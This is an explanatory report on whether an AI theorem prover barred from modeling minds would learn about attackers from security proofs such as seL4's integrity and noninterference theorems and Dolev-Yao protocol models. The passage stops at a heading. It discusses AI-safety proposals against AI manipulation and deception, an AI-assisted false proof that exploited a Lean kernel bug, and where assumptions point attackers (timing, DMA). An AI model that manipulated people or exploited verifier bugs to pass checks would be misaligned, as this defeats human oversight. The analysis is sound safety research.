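# Whether an AI prover barred from modeling minds learns about attackers from the security properties it proves

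## The restriction on modeling minds and the provers it would apply to

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as its designers intend. The designers write a specification, a formal statement of what the system must do or must never allow, with its definitions and assumptions. A person or program then has to find a proof that the system meets the specification. AI systems have recently become good at this. In this report, a prover is an AI system that takes a formal statement and searches for a proof of it.

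Some researchers in AI safety propose confining powerful AI systems mostly to mathematics, science and engineering, and keeping them from modeling people's minds. They reason that a system that knows little about people is poorly equipped to deceive them. Proving software secure seems a natural job for such a system, but people write security properties with attackers in mind, and attackers are people or other agents with aims of their own. Whether a prover can do the job without learning about attackers depends on what counts as learning about them and where in the work that knowledge would come from.

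### Provers, proof checkers and specifications

Compression software is an easy example because its central requirement, as Lean (2026) presents it, fits on one line: decompressing the compressed data returns the original data. Lean is a programming language that is also a system for writing proofs. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI with no special training for theorem proving translated zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean. After the translation passed the test suite, the AI proved it correct for every possible input.

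People can trust a formal proof without trusting the AI that found it. The proof is a long chain of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed list of logical rules. A small program called a proof checker goes through the steps and accepts or rejects the proof, which takes no ingenuity even if finding the proof took a great deal. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes two designs for proof systems. Some systems store the whole proof so that an independent program can recheck it, and a person who "absolutely distrusts the supplied proof" can write that program. Others, in the tradition of a 1970s system called LCF, discard the steps but let only a small core of code, the kernel, create theorems by applying the rules, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel.

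A prover can be large and complicated if a separate, simple checker verifies its proofs. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, which deals with programs that untrusted parties supply with a safety proof attached, requires the checker to be small, simple and readable, but describes provers as "often large and ugly" for reasons that go back to Gödel and Turing. This arrangement also appeals to people who worry about AI. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI system return each answer with a machine-checkable proof, since humans may not be able to understand its reasoning.

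The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that the user write the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through one or more kernels and confirms that it proves the user's statement. Independent checkers help, but they don't make the guarantee absolute, because checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026 Lean's maintainers fixed a kernel bug that, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement. According to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the false proof that exposed this bug was produced with AI assistance, and it also got past a slightly outdated version of an independent checker through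 an unrelated bug in that checker.

No proof checker can tell whether a specification expresses what people meant by it. Paulson writes that if the definitions are wrong, the proofs mean nothing. His "personal bugbear" is computer security, where he thinks researchers have often formalised their models in dubious ways to get the result they wanted. A checker also examines only the finished proof, not the system that found it. A prover can learn a good deal while finding a valid proof, so the restriction on modeling minds raises a question that proof checking does not answer.

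### What the restriction would keep out

The main source for the restriction is an essay, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), *Thoughts on Human Models*. Ramana Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. By "human models" they mean the models a system learns from what people say they want, how people behave and what they approve of, and also models that imitate other aspects of human thinking. They don't ask for a ban. They want more work on systems that do without human models, and they give these reasons for caution:

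- Audits become less independent, because when a system knows what people approve of, their approval of its output is weaker evidence that the output is good.
- Incorrectly encoded values are worse than abstract goals gone wrong: a system that by mistake pursues some objective without limit seems less dangerous if the objective is puzzle solving than if it is a garbled version of what people care about.
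- Manipulation gets easier with a good psychological model of the people whom the system would have to deceive.
- Threats become possible, because outsiders can gain leverage over a system that cares about human values by threatening those values.
- Mind crime, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating morally relevant beings inside a computation, becomes more likely if a model of a person shares whatever makes persons matter morally.
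- Unexpected agents may appear, since people pursue goals and a system built to predict them is somewhat more likely to develop subsystems with goals of their own.

Kumar and Garrabrant give these reasons different weight. They think the added risk of unexpected agents is small, and they note that this reason and mind crime depend more heavily on the claim that modeling human preferences makes a system more likely to simulate something human-like. They call the whole case less than decisive. The passage on manipulation matters most for security. It gives hacking into supposedly secure systems as one example of what a psychological model would help with, since the model could infer which mistakes people might make and which loopholes they might overlook, and people verifying software also look for overlooked loopholes.

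Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a training plan called STEM AI that is built on the same idea. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting the inside of a trained model, to make sure that it isn't thinking about anything outside those problems. Hubinger argues that such a model would be much less able to trick people than one with complex models of human behavior, and he refers to Kumar and Garrabrant for the longer argument. Theorem proving is one of his examples of STEM work where machine learning had already made progress.

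Hubinger also sees weaknesses in this plan. A model that considers only its sandbox could still create other models that look beyond it. A STEM AI also couldn't help align other AI systems with people, because its own safety is supposed to come from not thinking about people. Software security is hard to classify under this plan. It is engineering, and its theorems are mathematics, but people want those theorems to defend against other people. Hubinger gives no rule for deciding whether such work counts as inside the sandbox.

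Both proposals are about models of humans. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, sketches a wider ban, under which an AI does not model any mind in more detail than an approved class of models allows. Its designers would also want the ban to keep the system from modeling distant superintelligences and to make self-improvement somewhat less accessible to it. The difference matters for security because the attacker may be another AI system, which a prover could model in detail under a restriction on human models but not under a general ban.

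The wider ban is also much harder to enforce. Arbital's list of possible requirements includes a reliable way to detect every time the AI is modeling a human, even when it is modeling something else that humans have partly affected. That includes every specification and every program that a person wrote. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Arbital that the idea was too improbable to deserve much thought yet. He doubted that people would accept such a large loss of usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine being able to more or less control an AI and then getting into trouble because it started thinking about people. He thought such a bug would point to a deep problem that would also show up in other ways. His objection carries weight against using the restriction as a main line of defence, but it doesn't settle the narrower question of whether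 a given prover would in fact stay free of mind models. People can examine that question by looking at what provers read and produce.

### Puzzles carry traces of their designers

Kumar and Garrabrant give theorem proving as an example of a "human-independent task". But under the heading "Implicit Human Models", they concede that even tasks that seem independent "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". Their more obvious example is a mass transit system for a city, which nobody can specify without conveying something about the people who will ride it. The subtler example is a puzzle, which contains information about its designer however abstract it is, and more if the designer tuned it to encode a problem that people care about.

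Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents a similar idea in a fictional dialogue. One speaker suggests not telling an AI about humans, and the other replies that it may be able to deduce a lot from its own code. They end up with a machine that may only produce proofs of theorems chosen in advance. The proofs go to a verifier that outputs a single 0 or 1 and is then destroyed. The sceptical speaker grants that this might work but complains that the machine is now useless. The design restricts the prover's output almost to nothing but leaves the theorem it receives as informative as before.

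A security theorem is a puzzle of the tuned kind. The compression requirement also has a human origin, but one could infer little from it except that somebody wanted their data back. A requirement that one program must never be able to read another program's memory exists because somebody expected an attempt, and thought this memory worth protecting and that program worth suspecting. Applying the puzzle concession to security raises the questions of how much of this a prover could recover and whether it would amount to a model of anybody. Neither Kumar and Garrabrant nor Hubinger applies the concession this way, so this is an inference from their work. The concession also doesn't specify an amount. "At least a little" could mean too little to be useful, or enough to predict what somebody will do.

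### Three things that knowing about attackers can mean

Much of the difficulty arises because "knowing about attackers" can refer to very different kinds of knowledge. For example, a swimming pool locker might have a combination lock with four dials of ten digits each.

A capability bound specifies which operations an attacker can perform and what the attacker can observe. For the locker, the bound might be that the thief can turn the dials, pull the handle, and see and hear the lock, but cannot cut metal and has only one hour. It doesn't specify why he is there or what he will try first, so it applies equally to a bored child and a professional.

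An attack is a sequence of operations that violates the security property, which here means opening the door without having been given the combination. Suppose each dial clicks faintly at its correct digit. A thief can then set the dials one at a time, trying at most 40 positions, while blind guessing could take 10,000 combinations. The click is a fact about the lock, and anyone with good hearing can use it, whatever they want from the locker. If the designer had left hearing out of the capability bound, a proof that the locker withstands everyone within the bound might have been flawless, yet the locker would have been just as easy to open. This is a small example of Paulson's complaint about security models.

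A mind model is a representation of what an agent believes, wants or will choose, which one can use to predict that agent. Suppose a thief wants phones from swimmers' lockers and believes that swimmers like to use their year of birth as the combination. He will start with combinations in the 1980s, and he will give up when the attendant comes back from lunch. Someone who knows this can predict which lockers he will go for, and could also set a trap for him or talk him into something. The model has a second layer, the thief's own beliefs about how swimmers choose their combinations.

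A person can easily have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A locksmith may know about the click but not who steals from lockers, while the attendant knows the thief's habits but has never noticed the click. Someone who has read only the capability bound knows neither. Published security proofs, such as those for the operating-system kernel seL4, mostly establish bounds of this kind.

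Still, the bound depends on assumptions about people. It comes from a threat model, the designers' account, often in prose, of which attackers the system should withstand and which it ignores. The locker's bound is one hour because somebody estimated how long people swim, but the specification contains only the number. A prover can use that number without knowing where it came from, though a sufficiently capable one might try to work that out.

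The restriction, as Kumar and Garrabrant and Hubinger state it, targets models of human minds. A prover that discovered the click would comply with its wording but would also have a working method of breaking in, and breaking into secure systems is one of the things Kumar and Garrabrant hoped ignorance of people would make harder. Whether each of their reasons holds therefore depends on which kind of knowledge a prover acquires.

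### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the task

It also matters whether a prover's knowledge is in its weights or in the material supplied with a task. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and whatever they encode is available in every later task. A specification arrives with one task, along with source code, comments and libraries of earlier results. The model can use this material while it works, but keeps none of it afterwards unless the developers save the session and train on it. For example, a prover trained on thousands of faulty locks may check any new lock for clicks. A prover that only reads in a specification that the attacker can hear the dials has that fact for one task.

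The proposals mostly address what the model's weights contain. Hubinger would control what the model trains on. Kumar and Garrabrant think an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment is significantly less likely to develop human models than one trained on human-made text and video. Transparency tools would in principle also cover what the model thinks about during a task, since they are meant to show this while it works.

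The AI that verified the zlib translation was a general-purpose system, and such systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing. It would have had plenty of material for modeling people before it saw any specification, and a security theorem could add little to that. The restriction would rule this prover out. The question matters only for provers that developers train without human text from the beginning, and the zlib result is no evidence that such a prover could find the same proof.

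A prover with strong general reasoning and no data about humans might also infer something about a specification's author from the specification itself while working on a proof, as an archaeologist infers a diet from a set of tools. The inference would need both reasoning ability from the weights and clues from the task. Developers choose the training data and users can edit the specification, but neither directly controls what a capable system concludes by applying that ability to those clues.

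## What integrity and noninterference say about an attacker

What a prover could infer about attackers depends first on what its specification contains. Integrity and noninterference are good properties to examine because researchers have proved versions of both for the C code of seL4, a real operating-system kernel. Integrity means that a component changes only what the access policy allows. Noninterference means that what one component observes does not depend on another component's secrets. Both definitions refer only to states, commands and outputs, and neither mentions an attacker.

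### Noninterference in a system with two bits

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference with a simple model of a computer that has sets of users, states and commands. One function gives the next state when a user issues a command, and another gives the output each user sees in each state. They grant that users may also pick up information outside the system, but they don't try to describe that.

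In this model, one group of users does not interfere with a second group if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. To put this in symbols, let w be a sequence of commands, each marked with the user who issued it, that the machine carries out from its initial state. Let see(u, w) be the output that user u gets at the end, and let purge(G, w) be the same sequence after deleting every command from group G. Then group G does not interfere with group H if, for every sequence w and every user u in H,

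see(u, w) = see(u, purge(G, w)).

A security policy is a set of noninterference statements, which can also cover particular commands. Suppose the commands for creating, changing and deleting a certain file do not interfere with some user, and the file did not exist at the start. That user will then always get the answer that the file does not exist, whatever anyone else has done with it.

A system with two bits, one secret and one public, has only four states and is small enough to check by hand. The table lists each state as the secret bit followed by the public bit. An owner sees both bits and can flip the secret one. A visitor sees only the public bit and can flip it. The machine starts in state 00, and the policy's only requirement is that the owner does not interfere with the visitor.

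| State | Visitor sees | State after the owner flips | Visitor then sees | State after the visitor flips | Visitor then sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 01 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 00 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 00 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 01 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

In every row, the owner's flip leaves the visitor's view unchanged. The visitor's own flip changes the view in the same way whatever the secret bit is. The visitor sees 1 after flipping from 00 or 10, and 0 after flipping from 01 or 11. Deleting the owner's commands from a sequence of any length therefore cannot alter what the visitor sees at the end. For example, if the owner flips once and the visitor then flips three times, the machine ends in state 11. Without the owner's flip it ends in state 01, and the visitor sees 1 either way. An extra command that copied the secret bit into the public bit would make the check fail.

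In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) interprets a command and its output as an experiment that somebody performs to learn what happened earlier. His formula includes only the command and the output, not the purpose. Likewise, the table is the same whether the visitor is a spy or a program with a bug. But even if the bits were called a and b and the users 1 and 2, a reader could still tell from the policy which user's actions somebody wanted to hide from the other.

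Goguen and Meseguer consider people before the proof begins. They would first determine what security a community needs, then express those needs as a formal requirement, then model the system, and finally verify that the model meets the requirement. They regard only the last step as purely mathematical, and complain that most work on computer security had ignored the social context in which people use systems. A prover that receives a finished requirement and model starts at the last step, after people have decided what to hide and from whom.

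The definition also depends on unstated conditions. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, lists them: the initial state holds nothing sensitive, and information enters only through commands and leaves only through outputs. An operating system that has been running for a while does not meet the first condition, because its memory already holds other people's data. The seL4 confidentiality theorem deals with this by comparing states instead of deleting commands.

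### The integrity theorem

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system kernel that provides a few basic services and leaves the rest to the programs running on top of it. A program can use memory or send messages only if it has a capability, a token that names an object and the rights the program has over it. Programs can't forge capabilities.

*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves that the seL4 kernel enforces integrity, using Isabelle/HOL, a proof system in the LCF tradition. A running system can easily contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, so the paper groups objects under labels, roughly one per component, and summarises the capabilities in a policy graph. Each arrow in the graph represents a kind of authority that one component has over another. The kinds are Receive, Send, Reset, Grant, Write, Read and Everything, which means complete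 control. A later guide, *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems* (Brecknell, 2022), lists eleven kinds and uses the name Control instead of Everything.

Sewell and colleagues use the example of a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different security classifications. Information must never pass between the networks. A large, untrusted copy of Linux acts as the router and has access to only one network during its lifetime. When the user asks to switch, a small trusted manager destroys the router and starts a fresh one with access to the other network.

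Whether a change respects integrity depends on the state before it, the state after it and the component that is acting, which Sewell and colleagues call the subject. They write integrity(p, s, s′), where p bundles the policy graph, the labelling and the subject, and s and s′ are the earlier and later states. The relation holds if every kernel object, every piece of user memory and the record of which capabilities derive from which have changed only in acceptable ways. Eight rules define the acceptable changes to kernel objects, and the paper prints these as representative:

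- An object that carries the subject's own label may change in any way.
- Any object may stay as it was.
- If a thread is waiting for a message at an endpoint, and the graph gives the subject Send authority over that endpoint, then the message may overwrite the thread's registers and the thread may start running again.

The theorem applies when the kernel's invariants hold in state s, the running thread belongs to the subject, and s fits the policy, which means that the graph includes all the authority present in s and meets some conditions of its own. Under these conditions, any kernel call the thread makes results in a state s′ that satisfies integrity(p, s, s′). A companion theorem, authority confinement, shows that s′ still fits the policy, so the subject cannot use one call to gain authority for the next. Integrity is also transitive, so if the changes from s to s′ and from s′ to s″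 are both acceptable for the subject, the change from s to s″ is too.

Under the rule about the subject's own objects, a component may change itself in any way, so the proof does not have to separate malicious changes from innocent ones. It only has to show that nothing outside the component changes without authority. According to seL4's website, there have been no integrity defects in the verified code since the proof was finished. This is some evidence that such a bound is useful in practice, even though it doesn't describe what attackers try.

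One of the conditions on the graph shows how formalization removes references to a mind. The subject may not have complete control over any other component, because otherwise, Sewell and colleagues explain, it might "coerce the target into taking actions on its behalf". Their explanation sounds like it is about manipulation, but the formal condition is that if the graph contains an arrow labelled Everything from the subject to y, then y is the subject. A prover that uses this condition handles an equation between labels, which contains no concept of coercion.

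Someone who saw the graph with all the names removed could use the same condition to work out which component the designers have to trust. In the network example, the graph meets the condition when the subject is the router, the timer or the user interface, but not when it is the manager, which has too much authority. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the manager, and the verifiers have to reason about its code separately. This disclosure follows from how Sewell and colleagues use the theorem, though they don't present it as one.

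### Nonleakage compares states that look alike

Integrity restricts what a component can change, but not what it can learn. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues extended the work to confidentiality with a proof that covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. They assume that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. Proofcraft has since proved confidentiality for the kernel on 64-bit Arm processors, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

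Murray and colleagues divide the system into partitions, one for each component in the policy graph and one for the scheduler, which chooses what runs next. They use the graph to work out which partitions may send information to which others. In their small example, partition 2 can read a page of memory that belongs to partition 1, and partition 1 can send notifications to partition 2. Information may therefore flow from 1 to 2 but not back.

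Each partition has an extent, which is everything it can directly infer something about. Partition 2 can read from partition 1, so its extent covers both, while partition 1's extent covers only itself. Two states look alike to a partition if everything in its extent is identical in both. They look alike to the scheduler if its private records are the same in both, including which partition is running and how much of that partition's turn is left.

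Nonleakage is the requirement that states that look alike to a partition go on looking alike unless a permitted flow makes them differ. Let s and t be any two states that the system can reach, and let s′ and t′ be any states that it can reach from them in n steps. Write alike(p, s, t) if s and t look alike to partition p, and sources(n, s, p) for the set of partitions that may send information to p during n steps from s. Nonleakage requires, for all s, t, n and p:

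if alike(scheduler, s, t), and alike(q, s, t) for every q in sources(n, s, p), then alike(p, s′, t′).

The set of sources accounts for relays. Suppose partition 1 may send to 2, and 2 may send to 3, but 1 may not send directly to 3. If only 1 runs before 3 observes the system, then 1 is not among 3's sources, and 3's view must not depend on 1's data. If 2 runs in between, 1 becomes a source, because 2 could legitimately have passed 1's data on to 3.

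Nonleakage hides only the contents of the other partitions, so it is weaker in this respect than Goguen and Meseguer's definition, which also hides whether the other group did anything. Murray and colleagues chose nonleakage because seL4's partitions take turns on a fixed schedule that everyone may know, so hiding how many turns a partition has had would serve no purpose.

In the two-bit system, states 00 and 10 look alike to the visitor, and so do 01 and 11. If the owner may not send information to the visitor, the two states in each pair must still look alike to the visitor after any number of steps. The table already shows that they do, since the secret bit never affects the public one.

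### How user code enters the model

The theorem has to cover programs that nobody has written yet. The formal model represents a running program as a repeatable step in user mode, during which the program reads and writes its registers and the memory available to it. The step ends when the program calls the kernel, causes a fault or is interrupted. Murray and colleagues assume that a program can directly access only the registers and the memory pages it has the right to read, which lets them treat it as a deterministic function of those inputs. The theorem's hypotheses concern the kernel's invariants, the policy and the initial configuration, and do not restrict what that function does.

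For the visitor in the two-bit system, such a function takes the public bit and returns whether to flip it. There are four such functions: always flip, never flip, flip only a 0 and flip only a 1. Whichever one the visitor uses, the next public bit depends only on the current one. A spy and an honest user who ran the same program would be represented by the same function.

The attacker is assumed to be deterministic for a technical reason. Nonleakage compares every state that the system can reach from s with every state that it can reach from t, and s and t may be the same state. If the visitor decided by tossing a coin, two runs from state 00 could end with different public bits, which would count as a leak under the definition even though no secret was involved. Murray and colleagues confirm that their formulation allows no nondeterminism that users can see. The assumption therefore doesn't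 help a prover predict an attacker, because the prover knows that the function has one output for each input but not which output it is.

The assumption narrows the class of attackers somewhat. The model could still cover a program that uses random numbers if the numbers were put in its memory beforehand. An attacker who sends new instructions over a network while the program is running is harder to include, because those instructions would come from outside the model's registers and memory. On a literal reading, the formal attacker is therefore a program already on the machine, with no person watching the results and thinking of something else to try, although the prose description of the system allows for untrusted networks.

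### From the threat model to the theorem

Murray and colleagues also describe their attacker in ordinary prose, which includes a good deal of psychology. The attacker has a goal, knows some things and not others, and has accomplices. This threat model and the formal theorem appear in separate parts of the paper, so the line-by-line matching of the two in this table is an inference.

| Threat model in prose | Counterpart in the formal theorem |
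|---|---|
| All user-level code is malicious once the system has started | User code is an unspecified function of its registers and readable memory, with no test for malice |
| The malicious programs act in concert | The functions for all partitions are unspecified at once |
| The attacker's goal is to read or infer another partition's contents | A forbidden outcome: states that looked alike to a partition come to look different without a permitted flow |
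| The attacker knows the configuration and all the code, including the kernel | Both runs in each comparison use the same kernel, policy and schedule |
| The attacker does not know what other partitions contain | Contents outside the partition's sources may differ between the two starting states |
| The attacker may run any instructions and try any kernel call | Steps for user-mode activity and for each kind of entry into the kernel |
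| Timing channels are out of scope | Time appears only as a coarse count that all partitions may know |
| The machine is physically secure and its hardware is trustworthy | No steps for tampering or hardware faults |

The lines about what the attacker can do and see stay almost unchanged, because they set the capability bound that the theorem depends on. Any description of what the attacker is like either changes into something else or drops out.

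The integrity and noninterference proofs do not distinguish malice from error. An abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026) describes the purpose of the kernel's security theorems as keeping "attacks and bugs" in less critical components from spreading to critical ones. The proofs model a program that overwrites memory as an unspecified function, whether it does so by mistake or on purpose. A prover could therefore complete the whole proof without any reason to believe that attackers exist.

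Collusion needs no special treatment either. Two dishonest programs might agree on a code in advance, so that one can signal a secret through the order of its kernel calls. The theorem does not represent this agreement, but the unspecified functions already include a pair that would carry it out. If the policy forbids information to flow from the sender to the receiver, nothing the sender does changes what the receiver observes through the channels in the model. If the policy permits the flow, the programs can use it to pass the secret.

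A model of a mind would normally include a record of what somebody believes, but the theorem has no such record. It compares two runs in which everything the attacker is supposed to know is the same and everything else may differ. The unspecified functions include any program that an attacker with full knowledge of the kernel might write, so a prover never has to work out what the attacker would conclude from that knowledge.

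The attacker's goal leaves the clearest trace in the theorem. The theorem describes nobody who wants to read a secret, but it rules out leaks, so a reader can guess that somebody wants to prevent them. This is most directly evidence about the defender. Concluding that somebody else wants the secret takes a further step, and the theorem doesn't show who that is, how much they want it or what they would do to get it.

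Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, offer some definitions of security that support the same point. Security could mean withstanding the attacks people actually carry out over some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks feasible for attackers with specified computing and observing powers. The first meaning would seem to require a mind model to forecast what people will try. *BP* finds that many academics tend to favor the last meaning, and it is the one that fits the seL4 theorems.

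### What a prover could learn from the whole specification

A prover working on the kernel theorem alone would learn little about any particular attacker or victim. The policy is a variable in the theorem, and Sewell and colleagues let the labels be of "any convenient type". The theorem covers every policy that meets its conditions, so a prover can prove it without seeing a policy that mentions a bank, an army or a router.

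The prover would, however, see much of the kernel. The confidentiality proof uses a 4,970-line abstract specification that describes how the kernel handles every call. Murray and van Oorschot report that even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal methods, needed about a person-week to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. A prover that can find the proofs has to handle all the definitions in the specification. It then knows much the same things as the attacker in the prose threat model, who knows how the kernel works but not what is in other partitions' memory. This knowledge is about a machine, and it would help someone look for attacks.

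A prover can learn from the assumptions where to look for attacks. Some of them are formal hypotheses of the confidentiality theorem, so a prover can't avoid reading them. One requires the initial setup to turn off every interrupt except the timer's. Another requires each capability that crosses between components to have a spare copy that no component can reach, because deleting the last capability to an object has effects that another component could notice. From these hypotheses a capable prover might infer that interrupts and deletions can carry information on a system that is set up differently. Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's verifiers, made the general point about the assumptions behind the kernel's earlier correctness proof: "To attack any of these properties, this is where you would have to look" (quoted in Murray and van Oorschot).

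Other assumptions appear only in prose. Direct memory access, or DMA, lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* warns that such a device could overwrite the kernel, so DMA devices must be absent or behave properly. Some hardware can restrict which memory a device reaches, but the excerpted list in seL4's *Verified Configurations* includes no verified configuration that accounts for this hardware. Timing is the other large exclusion, and it affects only the confidentiality theorem. Murray and colleagues mention shared caches and a partition that delays the next one by making a kernel call just before its turn ends, which is enough detail for a reader to start devising an attack.

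A prover that received only the formal text would miss most of this. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a proof about Arm processors in which each instruction is modeled by its effect on registers, memory and a little other state. The model has no clock, so the proof implicitly assumes that the attacker can't measure time. A human expert can spot the omission by comparing the model with a real processor. A prover that had never encountered a real processor couldn't make that comparison, so it couldn't distinguish the missing clock from anything else the model leaves out. How much a prover can learn from an omission therefore depends on what it learned in training.

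The prover could still learn about people from names, comments and particular policies. Brecknell's example has components called Client and Server that share memory and exchange messages, and those names suggest which one asks and which one answers. The network example gives more detail. It has two classification levels, a user interface for switching between them, a router the designers don't trust and a manager they do. If the verifiers also supplied the prose threat model, the prover would read explicitly that the attacker wants to learn secrets and has accomplices. The proof needs none of this wording, but applying the theorem to a particular system does require the arrows of the policy graph.

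From this material, a prover would still learn more about the people who wrote the specification than about those who might attack the system. The seL4 threat model treats all user code as malicious, which is a worst-case assumption rather than an estimate of who is likely to attack. Sewell and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the designers treat every component as untrusted. Such a policy shows what may flow where but does not identify likely attackers. The graph for the network device reveals more, because the device's designers had to decide which of their own components to trust.

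## How a proof covers every attacker without predicting any of them

The seL4 theorems cover every program an attacker might run, far too many for a prover to examine one by one. The visitor in the two-bit system could run only four programs, but a visitor who saw ten bits and made the same yes-or-no decision could run any of 2^1024, since there are 1,024 possible views and two choices for each.

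To prove that every even number has an even square, mathematicians take an arbitrary even number, write it as 2k, and show that its square, 4k², is even. The argument assumes only that k is a whole number. A proof about all attackers likewise starts with an arbitrary attacker A and uses only what the capability bound allows A to do and observe.

Relying on a forecast of A's behavior would make such a proof less general. If one step assumed that A prefers money to causing trouble, the proof would cover only attackers with that preference. The proof checker would reject the step anyway, because the preference is neither a hypothesis of the theorem nor a consequence of its hypotheses. An accepted proof of this kind therefore can't depend on a prediction of what attackers will choose. But some proofs construct their own attackers, and it is less obvious that a prover can do that without modeling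 anybody.

### Checking single steps instead of whole attacks

An attack on a kernel may take thousands of steps, but a prover does not have to reason about whole sequences. *Unwinding and Inference Control* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1984) introduced an unwinding theorem, which gives a simple condition that holds exactly when a noninterference requirement does. A prover can check this condition one step at a time. Rushby later proved a version for policies that let information pass between two components only through a third.

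The seL4 proof uses a condition of this type. Let s and t be two states that the system can reach, and let r be the partition running in s. If s and t look alike to the scheduler, r is also the partition running in t. Let s′ and t′ be states that follow s and t after one step. The condition requires, for every partition p:

if alike(scheduler, s, t), and alike(p, s, t), and also alike(r, s, t) in case r may send information to p, then alike(p, s′, t′).

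Checking single steps is enough. Suppose a thousand-step attack made p's contents depend on a secret that the policy keeps from p. In two runs that differ only in that secret, everything that may influence p starts out the same, but p's contents end up different. At some first step, a difference must appear in p, or in a partition that may still influence p, without a permitted source. That step breaks the condition. So if no step can break the condition, no attack of any length can succeed within the model.

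Checking steps takes far less work than checking sequences. If a program can choose among ten kernel calls at every step, there are 10^20 sequences of twenty calls but only ten kinds of call to check. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues showed in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* that their unwinding conditions, which are checked one step at a time, are complete as well as sound, so the conditions hold whenever the security property does.

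Murray and colleagues split the seL4 proof into cases by whether the policy lets r send information to p. If it doesn't, and p is an ordinary partition, they use the integrity theorem to show that r's step leaves everything p can observe unchanged. So s′ looks like s to p, s looks like t, and t looks like t′, which means s′ looks like t′. The argument doesn't depend on what r did. If p is the scheduler, another partition's step changes only the clock's position in p's record, and the clock always moves to the next timer tick.

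If r may send information to p, the step may change p, and the verifiers have to show that the change is the same in both runs. Showing this took most of the effort. When r is running its own code, its registers and readable memory are the same in both runs. The model treats the code as deterministic, so the code does the same thing in both.

Kernel calls need more care. One call sends a message through an endpoint without making the sender wait. To handle it, the kernel has to read the endpoint's internal state, which the sender has no right to learn. The verifiers checked every possible endpoint state and showed that the sender observes the same result in all of them. They also had to show that a memory page shared by all threads keeps no trace of the previous partition after a switch. The information-flow security proofs took about 26 person-months and 27,756 lines of Isabelle. A prover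 doing this work would have to understand in detail where the kernel reads and writes.

Unwinding requires a model that lists every kind of step, and it covers only attackers who use the listed steps. Within that limit, one can bound a program's behavior without reading the program. Sewell and colleagues point out that the integrity theorem and the policy are enough to compute an upper bound on what a component can do, even if the component is a copy of Linux with millions of lines of code.

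### The Dolev-Yao attacker

An attacker on a network may intercept, alter and invent messages. The standard model of such an attacker comes from Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017) describes the Dolev-Yao attacker as one that controls the whole network and has unlimited computing power, but can manipulate messages only by fixed rules. The usual rules let the attacker split a message into parts, join parts, and encrypt or decrypt with keys it already has.

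Suppose Alice sends her name along with a card number encrypted under a key k. The attacker can change the name or resend the encrypted part later, but the only rule for decrypting that part requires k. To prove that the number stays secret, a prover assumes that the attacker has neither k nor the number, then again checks single steps, showing that no rule applied to any message the protocol produces gives the attacker either one.

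Most tools for verifying protocols assumed without proof that these few rules cover even stronger attackers. Lindell and Cervesato (2001) made this claim in the title of a short conference presentation, *The Dolev-Yao Intruder is the Most Powerful Attacker*. In *Data Access Specification and the Most Powerful Symbolic Attacker in MSR*, Cervesato (2003) proves that the Dolev-Yao attacker can emulate any other adversary in the symbolic setting of MSR, a language that describes a protocol as rules for rewriting a collection of facts.

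The result needs a check, called data access specification, that catches errors such as a participant using a key she isn't entitled to. Without such a restriction, one could define an adversary that uses a key k without first obtaining it. The Dolev-Yao attacker has to obtain k through the rules, so it couldn't do everything that adversary could.

The Dolev-Yao attacker has no particular insight, but it is the strongest attacker because it may apply any rule at any time, so its possible behaviors include every other attacker's. Similarly, a thief who may try all 10,000 combinations of a swimming pool locker can make every guess available to a thief who starts with birth years in the 1980s. A proof that the locker withstands the first thief therefore covers the second, without assuming anything about how people choose combinations.

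In *Dolev-Yao is no better than Machiavelli*, Syverson, Meadows and Cervesato compare the Dolev-Yao attacker with a "Machiavellian" adversary, which sounds as if it has a personality. Its dishonest participants won't share their long-term secrets with each other and won't send arbitrary messages. The paper shows that this apparently weaker adversary can still carry out every Dolev-Yao attack on common protocols. The participants' reluctance to share matters to the result only because it limits which messages they send, and a prover can use that limit without knowing why they are reluctant.

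The word "strongest" holds only within the symbolic model, which treats encryption as a sealed box. Backes and Schunter (2006) argue that Dolev-Yao models are too simplified to support proofs against arbitrary attacks, though they accept that people have used them successfully to find flaws. Their example is a protocol that had a security proof in such a model. They object that the models leave out operations, which a prover would address with a better description of encryption.

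### An attacker that only passes messages on

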